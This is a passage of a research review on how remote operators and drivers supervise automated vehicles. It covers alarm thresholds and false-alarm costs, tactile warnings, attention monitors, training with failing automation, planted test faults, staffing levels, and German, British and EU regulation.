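The calculation assumes that every alarm leads to action. That is reasonable if the vehicle responds by itself, for example by slowing slightly whenever the alarm condition occurs, because software responds to every alarm in the same way. But an operator who has checked 29 vehicles in a row and found nothing wrong may not hurry to check the 30th.

Comparing the optimal threshold with a stricter one of 1.5 shows how much this matters. The losses below are totals over 10,000 intervals, measured in units of the loss from one false alarm.

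| | Threshold 0.65 | Threshold 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Faults that trigger an alarm** | 91 of 100 | 69 of 100 |
| **False alarms** | 2,558 | 661 |
| **Alarms that are real** | 3.4% | 9.5% |
| **Cost if somebody acts on every alarm** | 4,323 | 6,832 |

With no alarm, the cost would be 20,000. If operators act on every alarm, the more sensitive setting is clearly better. But suppose the operator with the sensitive alarm starts to ignore some alarms and can't tell which are real, while an operator with the stricter alarm still responds every time. The sensitive alarm then loses its advantage once its operator ignores more than about 16% of alarms. With invented response rates of 50% for the sensitive alarm and 90% for the stricter one, the costs are about 12,200 and 8,100.

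The harm a false alarm does also depends on how busy the monitor is. If each interval lasts a minute, the sensitive alarm on one vehicle sounds about 16 times an hour, and a fleet of ten produces an alarm about every 23 seconds. If each check took 13 seconds, about as long as the average response in the Coventry experiment, alarms would fill more than half of the monitor's time. Another false alarm would then do more harm than the first, because it would delay the response to a real one.

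Removing as many false alarms as possible can be a mistake, because in this example a threshold strict enough to make most alarms real would hide most faults. Operators can also cope with false alarms if checking is easy and they see the alarm as a reason to look, as the Air Force officers apparently did with their attack warning. Designers therefore have to estimate how operators will respond at each setting, preferably by testing it with them, before calling any threshold optimal.

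### Graded alarms and stated reasons

A single-level alarm sounds the same whether the evidence of a fault just passes the threshold or far exceeds it. A likelihood alarm has two or more levels, which indicate to the operator how probable a fault is. In the worked example, the designer could keep the threshold at 0.65 for a quiet caution and add a second at 2.5 for an urgent alarm.

| | Faults | Healthy intervals | Chance of a fault |
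|---|---|---|---|
| **Urgent alarm** | 31 | 62 | 33% |
| **Caution** | 60 | 2,496 | 2.4% |
| **Silence** | 9 | 7,342 | 0.12% |

An operator now has good reason to stop other work for an urgent alarm, because one in three is real. Cautions can wait for a free moment, but twice as many faults produce a caution as produce an urgent alarm. An operator who responds to every urgent alarm but no cautions will miss 69 faults in 100, compared with the nine that the vehicle itself misses. The grades help operators decide what to check first, but someone still has to check the cautions.

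The evidence that graded alarms improve performance is weaker than the reasoning for them. The 2007 cockpit paper left open whether they help. In a slightly different test, Schuler told people in advance how often the alarms and silences would be right, and they adjusted their behaviour only slightly faster than people who had to learn this from experience. Prior information may help more in a real control room, where operators gain experience of faults slowly, but only if the figures still apply after a software update or in fog.

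Adding a reason to an alarm makes it quicker to check. An operator who reads "Front camera disagrees with lidar on the left" knows which picture to open. The drone pilots who had learned to doubt their alarm spent several seconds examining the gauges each time, and a specific reason could shorten that step. Reasons could also lower the best threshold. If they halved the cost of a false alarm, β in the worked example would fall from 0.495 to about 0.25, and the designer could set the alarm to sound on weaker evidence.

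The operator must be able to inspect what an alarm reports, as with reasons on a status display. A wrong diagnosis may do more harm than no diagnosis, so the safest wording describes the evidence ("no movement for 90 seconds after the light turned green") and leaves the diagnosis to the operator.

### When an alarm should sound

Uber's test car in Tempe sounded its alert 0.2 seconds before impact, too late for anyone to act on it. An earlier alarm gives operators more time to respond, but it is usually based on weaker evidence. If an earlier alarm reduced d′ from 2 to 1 in the worked example, the optimal threshold would produce false alarms in 58% of healthy intervals. Only 1.5% of alarms would be real, so operators would have much less reason to respond.

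Two-stage warnings are an attempt to get around this. An early, mild notice prepares the operator, and a stronger alarm calls for action if the problem persists. More false warnings are acceptable at the first stage because it requires less of the operator. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) cites a driving experiment in which two-stage warnings improved situation awareness and reduced stress during takeovers, compared with a single alert.

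People may wait for the second stage before acting. In Petersen and colleagues' study, drivers took control later when a second message told them whether to act. If the first stage always precedes the second, supervisors can learn that the first never requires them to do anything. Designers can reduce this risk by giving the first stage a small task, such as opening the vehicle's camera view. They should also let fast-developing problems go straight to the second stage.

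### One alarm for many vehicles

In a fleet, alarms that are tolerable one at a time can become unmanageable when many arrive at once, as Waymo's requests did in the San Francisco blackout. A control centre could combine such alarms into one message, such as "12 cars report dark traffic signals in this district", and let an operator deal with them together.

Grouping alarms can also provide evidence that no single alarm does. The stricter alarm from the worked example sounds falsely in 6.7% of healthy intervals. If ten cars on the same street used it and their false alarms were independent, five or more would sound a false alarm in the same interval only about once in 4,000 intervals. Five simultaneous alarms therefore almost certainly have a common cause, which may be a real hazard, such as a flood, or sun glare affecting every camera. An operator can often tell which from the video of one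 or two of the cars.

Grouping alarms can hide a vehicle whose problem differs from the rest. If 12 cars are waiting at unlit traffic signals and one is blocking an ambulance, an operator who dismisses the group also dismisses that car's alarm. The system should therefore keep a separate alarm for any vehicle that has been stationary for unusually long, is near an emergency vehicle, or has reported a possible collision. These suggestions are based on the arithmetic and one bad evening in San Francisco, so a control centre would need to test them before relying on them.

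### Sound and touch

People can miss a visual alarm if they are looking elsewhere, but sound and vibration reach them wherever they look. *Buzz Buzz* (Pandey, 2021) reviews two experiments that compared takeover requests by sight, sound and touch. In one, requests that used all three did best and visual requests alone did worst. Other drivers rated warnings with more channels as more urgent, but also as more annoying. For a remote monitor who may hear hundreds of alarms in a shift, that annoyance is a reason to reserve the full combination for the few alarms most likely to be real.

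Each channel has its own faults. A sound can interrupt work even when the alarm is false, which is one explanation Dixon and colleagues gave for the poor tracking in their false-alarm group. Someone who misses a sound also cannot go back to it, as with the chirp from the Royal Majesty's GPS receiver. Vibration does not disturb colleagues, but the operator has to learn what each pattern means. According to research that Wang and colleagues cite, people recognise vibrations on the torso less accurately when the patterns combine direction with height.

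The Cranfield University team published its own test of vibration in October 2026. Eighteen students and researchers monitored a simulated autonomous car and a simulated drone. In some trials they watched three large screens. In others the screens were off and they wore a vest with 40 small motors that vibrated to show where each hazard was coming from, and in the rest they had both. Each trial began with about ten seconds of uneventful travel. A one-second tone then sounded, and up to three other vehicles converged on the car or drone at 15 m/s. Participants pressed a key when they were ready, said how many hazards there were and where they came from, and filled in two questionnaires.

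| | Screens only | Vest only | Screens and vest |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-rated awareness, car** | 21.3 | 23.7 | 25.5 |
| **Self-rated awareness, drone** | 16.0 | 21.5 | 21.5 |
| **Self-rated workload, car** | 4.74 | 4.64 | 4.81 |
| **Self-rated workload, drone** | 5.44 | 5.53 | 5.79 |

Both conditions with the vest produced significantly higher awareness scores than the screens alone, and the two vest conditions did not differ significantly. Workload did not differ significantly between the three conditions. Participants gave the drone lower awareness scores and higher workload scores than the car, perhaps because hazards could come from 14 positions at three heights instead of eight positions on the ground. Wang and colleagues conclude that vibration alone is enough for hazard awareness.

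That conclusion goes too far. The awareness score comes from participants' own ratings. It adds together how well they thought they understood the situation and how much attention they had available, then subtracts how demanding the situation seemed. People who cannot see 14 drones may well find the scene less demanding, which would raise their score. Based on the published averages, lower demand ratings account for more than half of the vest's advantage over the screens in both scenarios, and the vest alone did not significantly improve ratings of understanding. Participants also said aloud where the hazards were, which could have provided an objective test, but the analysis uses only the ratings. The finding on workload is weak too, because the experiment had only a 39% chance of detecting an effect of the size it observed.

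The experiment is also weak evidence about how people supervise a reliable fleet. Every trial contained hazards, and a tone announced each one in all three conditions, so participants never had to notice a problem unprompted. Each person spent only about three minutes of the 18 trials watching while nothing went wrong. The vest gave no false alarms and missed no hazards, so participants had no reason to distrust it. An operator who has worn such a vest through weeks of normal reports and a few hundred false alarms might respond quite differently.

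Pandey measured awareness more directly in a 2021 doctoral thesis, posted as a preprint in March 2026. Drivers played the game Fruit Ninja in a simulated car that drove itself at Level 4. Some received vibrations that described the road and traffic, using patterns that Pandey had first tested to see which ones people confused. Drivers then answered factual questions about five scenarios. Those who had felt the vibrations gave more correct answers, looked up at the road less often, and seemed to play the game just as well.

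This is better evidence that touch can convey what is happening, because a driver who was confident but wrong about the road would have scored badly. Pandey also makes the useful suggestion that routine updates use touch alone. Takeover requests will probably combine sight, sound and touch, so drivers would be less likely to mistake an update for a takeover request.

Looking up less is reasonable in a Level 4 car but would be dangerous in a Level 2 car, where the device would stay still if the software failed to detect a pedestrian.

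## Working practices that keep operators checking

An alarm cannot warn of a problem that the vehicle has not detected, so the supervisor has to check without being prompted. Carmakers and control centres can make these checks more likely by changing the supervisor's work.

Cabrall, Eriksson and colleagues (2019), in *How to keep drivers engaged while supervising driving automation?*, sorted the recommendations of 34 publications into six options. Three researchers each chose the option that best fitted a publication's conclusions and could add a second choice.

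| Option | What it could mean for a vehicle supervisor | Share of publications |
|---|---|---|
| **Avoid the role** | Build only cars that a person drives or that need no driver | Under 5% |
| **Reduce the role** | Hand control back to the person at intervals | About 50% |
| **Change how the role feels** | Let the person drive, with software as a backup | Under 20% |
| **Train, select or reward people** | Practise with automation that fails | About 50% |
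| **Support the person's thinking** | Show clear status and reasons | 70% or more |
| **Use the surroundings** | Relate the vehicle's status to nearby traffic | 70% or more |

The shares reflect what researchers recommended and don't measure whether it worked. All three raters made the same first choice for only six of the 34 publications, and only two of the publications were about cars. The share for avoiding the role may be low because the search looked for ways to keep people's attention on supervision, so it would rarely find arguments for abolishing it. Even a car without a driver usually has a remote supervisor. The last two options are mostly about displays, while the others change the work itself.

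### What an attention monitor measures

The simplest attention monitors detect small turning forces on the steering wheel, as a sign that the driver's hands are on it. Others use a camera to estimate which way the driver's head or eyes are pointing. If the monitor goes too long without detecting the expected sign of attention, the car reminds the driver, and the reminders become more insistent if the driver doesn't respond.

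Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024), in *Finding windows of opportunity*, studied 14 people who had never used partial automation and who each drove a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month. At the time, Autopilot monitored drivers through steering force rather than the cars' driver-facing cameras. A reminder began with a written message and a flashing blue light, then added tones. If the driver still did nothing, the car slowed down and turned off automatic steering for the rest of the trip. In an earlier version that Cabrall and colleagues timed from owners' videos, automatic steering turned off 30 seconds after the first warning, long enough for a car at 70 mph to travel almost a kilometre.

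The drivers received 3,858 reminders in just over 12,000 miles, or about one every three miles, according to IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024). Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of initial reminders rose by 26%, but the rate of escalations fell by 64% because drivers had learned to nudge the wheel before the reminders escalated. A carmaker that counted only escalations would have seen a large improvement, even though drivers spent more of the period around each reminder looking away from the road or doing something else.

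Drivers already had at least one hand on the wheel for about half of the reminders, so they had some reason to treat the reminders as a nuisance. One driver accounted for 12 of the 16 times that the car withdrew automatic steering, so the study is a poor guide to how common serious misuse is. The researchers analysed behaviour only during the reminders and for ten seconds before and after each one, and attention may have changed differently during the rest of the drive.

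An operator can satisfy a steering sensor without looking up. A camera should be harder to fool, and software can use its images to compare the operator's gaze with what is happening outside. Gerling Konrad, Berrio and colleagues (2023), in *Classification of Safety Driver Attention During Autonomous Vehicle Operation*, tried this with seven people acting as safety operators on 25 laps of a route in Sydney. An infrared camera tracked each person's head direction, and software compared it with the pedestrians and vehicles the car detected near a busy junction. An object in the centre of the person's estimated field of vision counted fully, and one at the edge counted half. The software classed attention as low on 10 laps and regular on 15, and the researchers report that attention fell as people became used to the car.

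"Low" is relative here, because the software sorted the laps into two groups without an outside standard for how much attention was enough. The method has a more serious weakness as a defence against silent failures. It takes its list of objects from the car's own sensors and software, so an operator's score would not drop for failing to look at a pedestrian the car had missed.

### Looking at a hazard and reacting to it

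Even a perfect camera record of where someone looked would not show whether they were ready to act. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018) describes three test-track experiments in which 106 drivers supervised highly reliable automation for 30 minutes. The vehicle in front then moved out of the lane, revealing a stationary car or a garbage bag. Reminders had kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, yet 21 of 76 drivers hit the object while looking at it. They seem to have expected the car to deal with it.

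*When Context Dominates* (2026) found that the type of hazard was the main influence on how drivers took over. It recommends earlier or more urgent alerts for moving pedestrians, and argues that designers should consider the quality of a driver's engagement as well as the amount of distraction. These alerts work only if the car has recognised the pedestrian. If the car fails without warning, the driver has to be ready already, and neither steering force nor gaze measures that readiness directly.

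Attention monitors are still worth having, since a driver who is looking at a phone is unlikely to see a hazard. They also seem acceptable to many drivers. In *Subaru drivers’ experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system* (Cox, Teoh and Cicchino, 2025), 87% of 3,475 surveyed owners of cars with a monitoring camera said they had it on for most or all of their trips. Monash University's *Driver monitoring technology could prevent thousands of serious road injuries* estimates that cameras linked to existing driver-assistance systems could prevent or mitigate nearly 40,000 serious-injury crashes in the Australian state of Victoria over 30 years, at a worthwhile cost. That estimate covers road crashes in general, so it does not show how much a camera would help someone supervising automation.

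### Practising with automation that fails

If the drivers on the test track crashed because they expected the car to cope, seeing it fail beforehand might have helped them react sooner. The best evidence for training people with such failures comes from process control. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) describes an experiment in which engineering students looked after a spacecraft's simulated life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke and offered a diagnosis. The experimenters told all the students that the aid could fail and that they should check it. During training, half of the students also experienced two faults that the aid missed.

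In the test, the aid handled nine faults correctly and then gave no alarm for the tenth. Eighty percent of the students who had only heard about failures missed it, compared with 18% of those who had experienced them. These percentages match eight of ten students and two of eleven, so the size of the benefit is uncertain, although the difference is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.01). When the aid missed another fault soon afterwards, everyone had already experienced a miss, and the two groups did about equally well.

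The training did not help with a different kind of failure. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 74% of students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. Practice with wrong diagnoses may be limited in the same way. In earlier work that Bahner and colleagues describe, people who had this practice checked later diagnoses more thoroughly but did not monitor more closely when the aid reported nothing. An experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey also found that experiencing failures during training made people less complacent. A course for taxi monitors would therefore need to include several kinds of failure, such as a missing alert, a false reason for a stop and a position that has stopped updating.

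It is less clear how long the benefit lasts. In *Misuse of automation* (2010), Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey tested 88 students on a similar task. The aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end of the session, after five or 20 correct ones. Half of the students had also received a wrong diagnosis at the start. The table shows how many followed the final wrong diagnosis.

| | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses |
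|---|---|---|
| **No earlier failure** | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 |
| **Earlier failure** | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

Overall, an early failure cut the error rate from 20.4% to 4.5%, a significant difference, but nearly all of that difference came from the shorter sessions. After 20 correct diagnoses, the groups differed by one person. The numbers are too small to show that the benefit had faded, but they also give no evidence that it would last through the thousands of normal reports a vehicle may send between failures.

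*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concludes that training cannot prevent automation bias. Reichenbach and colleagues' result is consistent with this if "prevent" means "eliminate". Their students made fewer errors after an early failure, but some still followed bad advice.

This training adds little time for an operator who already trains on a simulator, since Bahner and colleagues fitted both failures into an hour of practice. The likely side effect is too much distrust. In Reichenbach and colleagues' longer sessions, trust fell sharply after the early failure, recovered slowly as the aid kept working, and never reached the level of the students who had seen no failure. The training is meant to reduce trust somewhat, but an operator who doubts every message may spend time on sound vehicles when other vehicles need it more.

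### Planted faults

Refresher training can keep operators' experience of failure recent, and so can planting faults during ordinary shifts. Airport security software already does something like this by inserting pictures of weapons into X-ray images of bags, then telling the screener that the item was a test. A control centre could show an operator a green status beside a recorded video of a stuck taxi.

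Planting faults would also let a centre measure how often its staff catch silent failures, which is difficult in a safe service because real failures are rare. A centre with four silent failures a year would need 25 years to collect 100, but it could plant 100 in a few months. If the staff caught 80, the centre could estimate their detection rate at 80%, give or take about eight percentage points. The estimate would apply only to the kinds of fault the centre had thought to plant.

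The main risk is that people start to treat real faults as tests. With 20 planted faults and two real ones a month, a fault that a monitor finds has a 91% chance of being a test. The monitor therefore has to respond to both in the same way, and should learn which it was only after responding. The software must also drop a test immediately if the real vehicle behind it needs help. Staff may resent the tests, particularly if managers use the results for discipline. Planted faults could also give a poor reputation to a vehicle that has never failed.

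The airport example does not show whether this would work for vehicles, because a screener has to judge each bag, whereas a monitor may be looking at a different car when a fault appears. The early failure in Reichenbach and colleagues' study is closer to the proposal because it happened during the work, but that work was a spacecraft simulation lasting two hours at most. A trial would have to run for months and count missed real faults as well as planted ones.

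### Giving the task back for a while

Planted faults make people look for errors in the automation, but operators may also monitor it better after briefly doing its job themselves. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996), in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, used a flight simulation like the one in the 1993 experiments, with an automated routine monitoring the engines. Everyone was poor at detecting the routine's failures during the first 40 minutes. Some participants then monitored the engines themselves for ten minutes before the automation resumed. In the remaining 40 minutes, they detected significantly more of its failures than participants who never took over the task.

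One group took the task back at a fixed time. In another, only people who had been detecting too few failures took it back. Both methods worked. The second interrupts fewer people, but it requires a record of how well each person has been monitoring. In a real control room, that record might have to come from planted faults.

Cabrall and colleagues describe a 1995 experiment that alternated manual and automated control every 15, 30 or 60 seconds. People performed better with the shorter cycles but had a higher workload, and the researchers warned that very short cycles disrupt other tasks. Cabrall and colleagues also describe a 2014 driving simulation that compared returning control to drivers on a fixed schedule with returning it based on how long they had been looking away. Drivers controlled the car better with the fixed schedule, possibly because the second method returned control just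 when they had stopped watching the road.

Having remote staff drive taxis over a data link every half hour to keep them alert would add a danger. The 1996 flight experiment suggests a safer version, since participants took back a monitoring task. A centre could hide a car's own assessment for a few minutes and ask the operator to judge from the video whether the lane is blocked, while the car continues to drive itself. The experiment did not show that this would work with vehicles, or that the benefit would last beyond 40 minutes.

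### Scheduled checks

A control centre can also tell staff to check every vehicle at set times. Suppose a thorough check takes 20 seconds and each car gets one every ten minutes. Checking seven cars would take about 23% of a monitor's time, but checking 43 would require more than 14 minutes of work every ten minutes. Some faults would also start and end between checks. Only half of the faults lasting five minutes would be present during a check, so a monitor who recognises 80% of the faults present would catch 40% of all five-minute faults.

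Practices that keep operators checking are likely to make some of them check by habit, without taking in what they see. Eleven of the students in Reichenbach and colleagues' study followed the final wrong diagnosis, and five of them had looked at every reading they needed to reject it. Four of those five seem to have looked without taking in the readings, yet a log of mouse clicks would have recorded complete checks for all five. Regular checks can also fail when they don't use an independent source, as the hourly plots on the Royal Majesty did.

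A check is harder to do without thinking if the operator has to produce an answer. For example, the operator could name the street from the camera view before the screen shows the car's reported position. This takes longer than ticking a box, and the software would have to accept "unclear" as an answer, or operators will learn to guess.

### Shorter watches and smaller fleets

Shorter watches are meant to reduce the vigilance decrement, but most of it would still occur in a half-hour watch, because most of the decline among the 60 simulator drivers came within the first 20 minutes.

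Ten-minute watches would need many more handovers than two-hour watches. If the outgoing and incoming monitors overlap for two minutes, the overlap adds 20% to staff time for a ten-minute watch and under 2% for a two-hour watch. Each handover can also pass on a mistake, such as the wrongly identified buoy on the Royal Majesty. Rotating people between monitoring and other duties within a shift seems more practical, though the best interval probably depends on the work. A lapse of a few seconds is acceptable when someone is watching for stopped cars, but not when they are watching for cars drifting out of lane.

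Monitors with fewer cars can give each one more attention, but employing more monitors is expensive. At seven cars per person, the top of the range that worked best in the Coventry experiment, a fleet of 3,000 would need about 430 monitors at a time if every car were on the road, compared with the 70 assistants Waymo reported. Monitors with fewer cars also have fewer faults to find, so their work is duller, and they may intervene needlessly, as people did with three cars in Coventry. A limit on cars per monitor is therefore best combined with a way to check that monitors use the extra time well.

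### What the law asks for

Laws on attention monitoring mostly concern drivers. Under the EU's General Safety Regulation, every new vehicle manufactured from 7 July 2024 must have a drowsiness and attention warning, as *Driver-Net* (2025) notes. The regulation also requires all new cars to have a system that warns distracted drivers from 7 July 2026. UN Regulation 171, which took effect in September 2024, covers Level 2 systems and requires them to monitor whether the driver is still engaged. The United States does not apply UN vehicle regulations. NHTSA's 2021 standing order required companies to report certain crashes involving driver assistance or automated driving, but it set no rules for how to monitor a driver or how many vehicles a remote worker may watch.

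Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, requires a human "technical supervisor" for driverless cars. The supervisor must check the manoeuvres the car proposes, deactivate the car when it signals the need, and evaluate the signals it sends about its own condition. Each duty starts with a report from the car, so a failure the car doesn't report may not trigger any of them.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for licensed operators with general responsibility for detecting and responding to problems during journeys with no responsible person in the vehicle. The duty to detect problems applies whether or not the vehicle has requested help. The Act leaves the detailed requirements to regulations, which could specify how often an operator must check a vehicle that reports nothing wrong.
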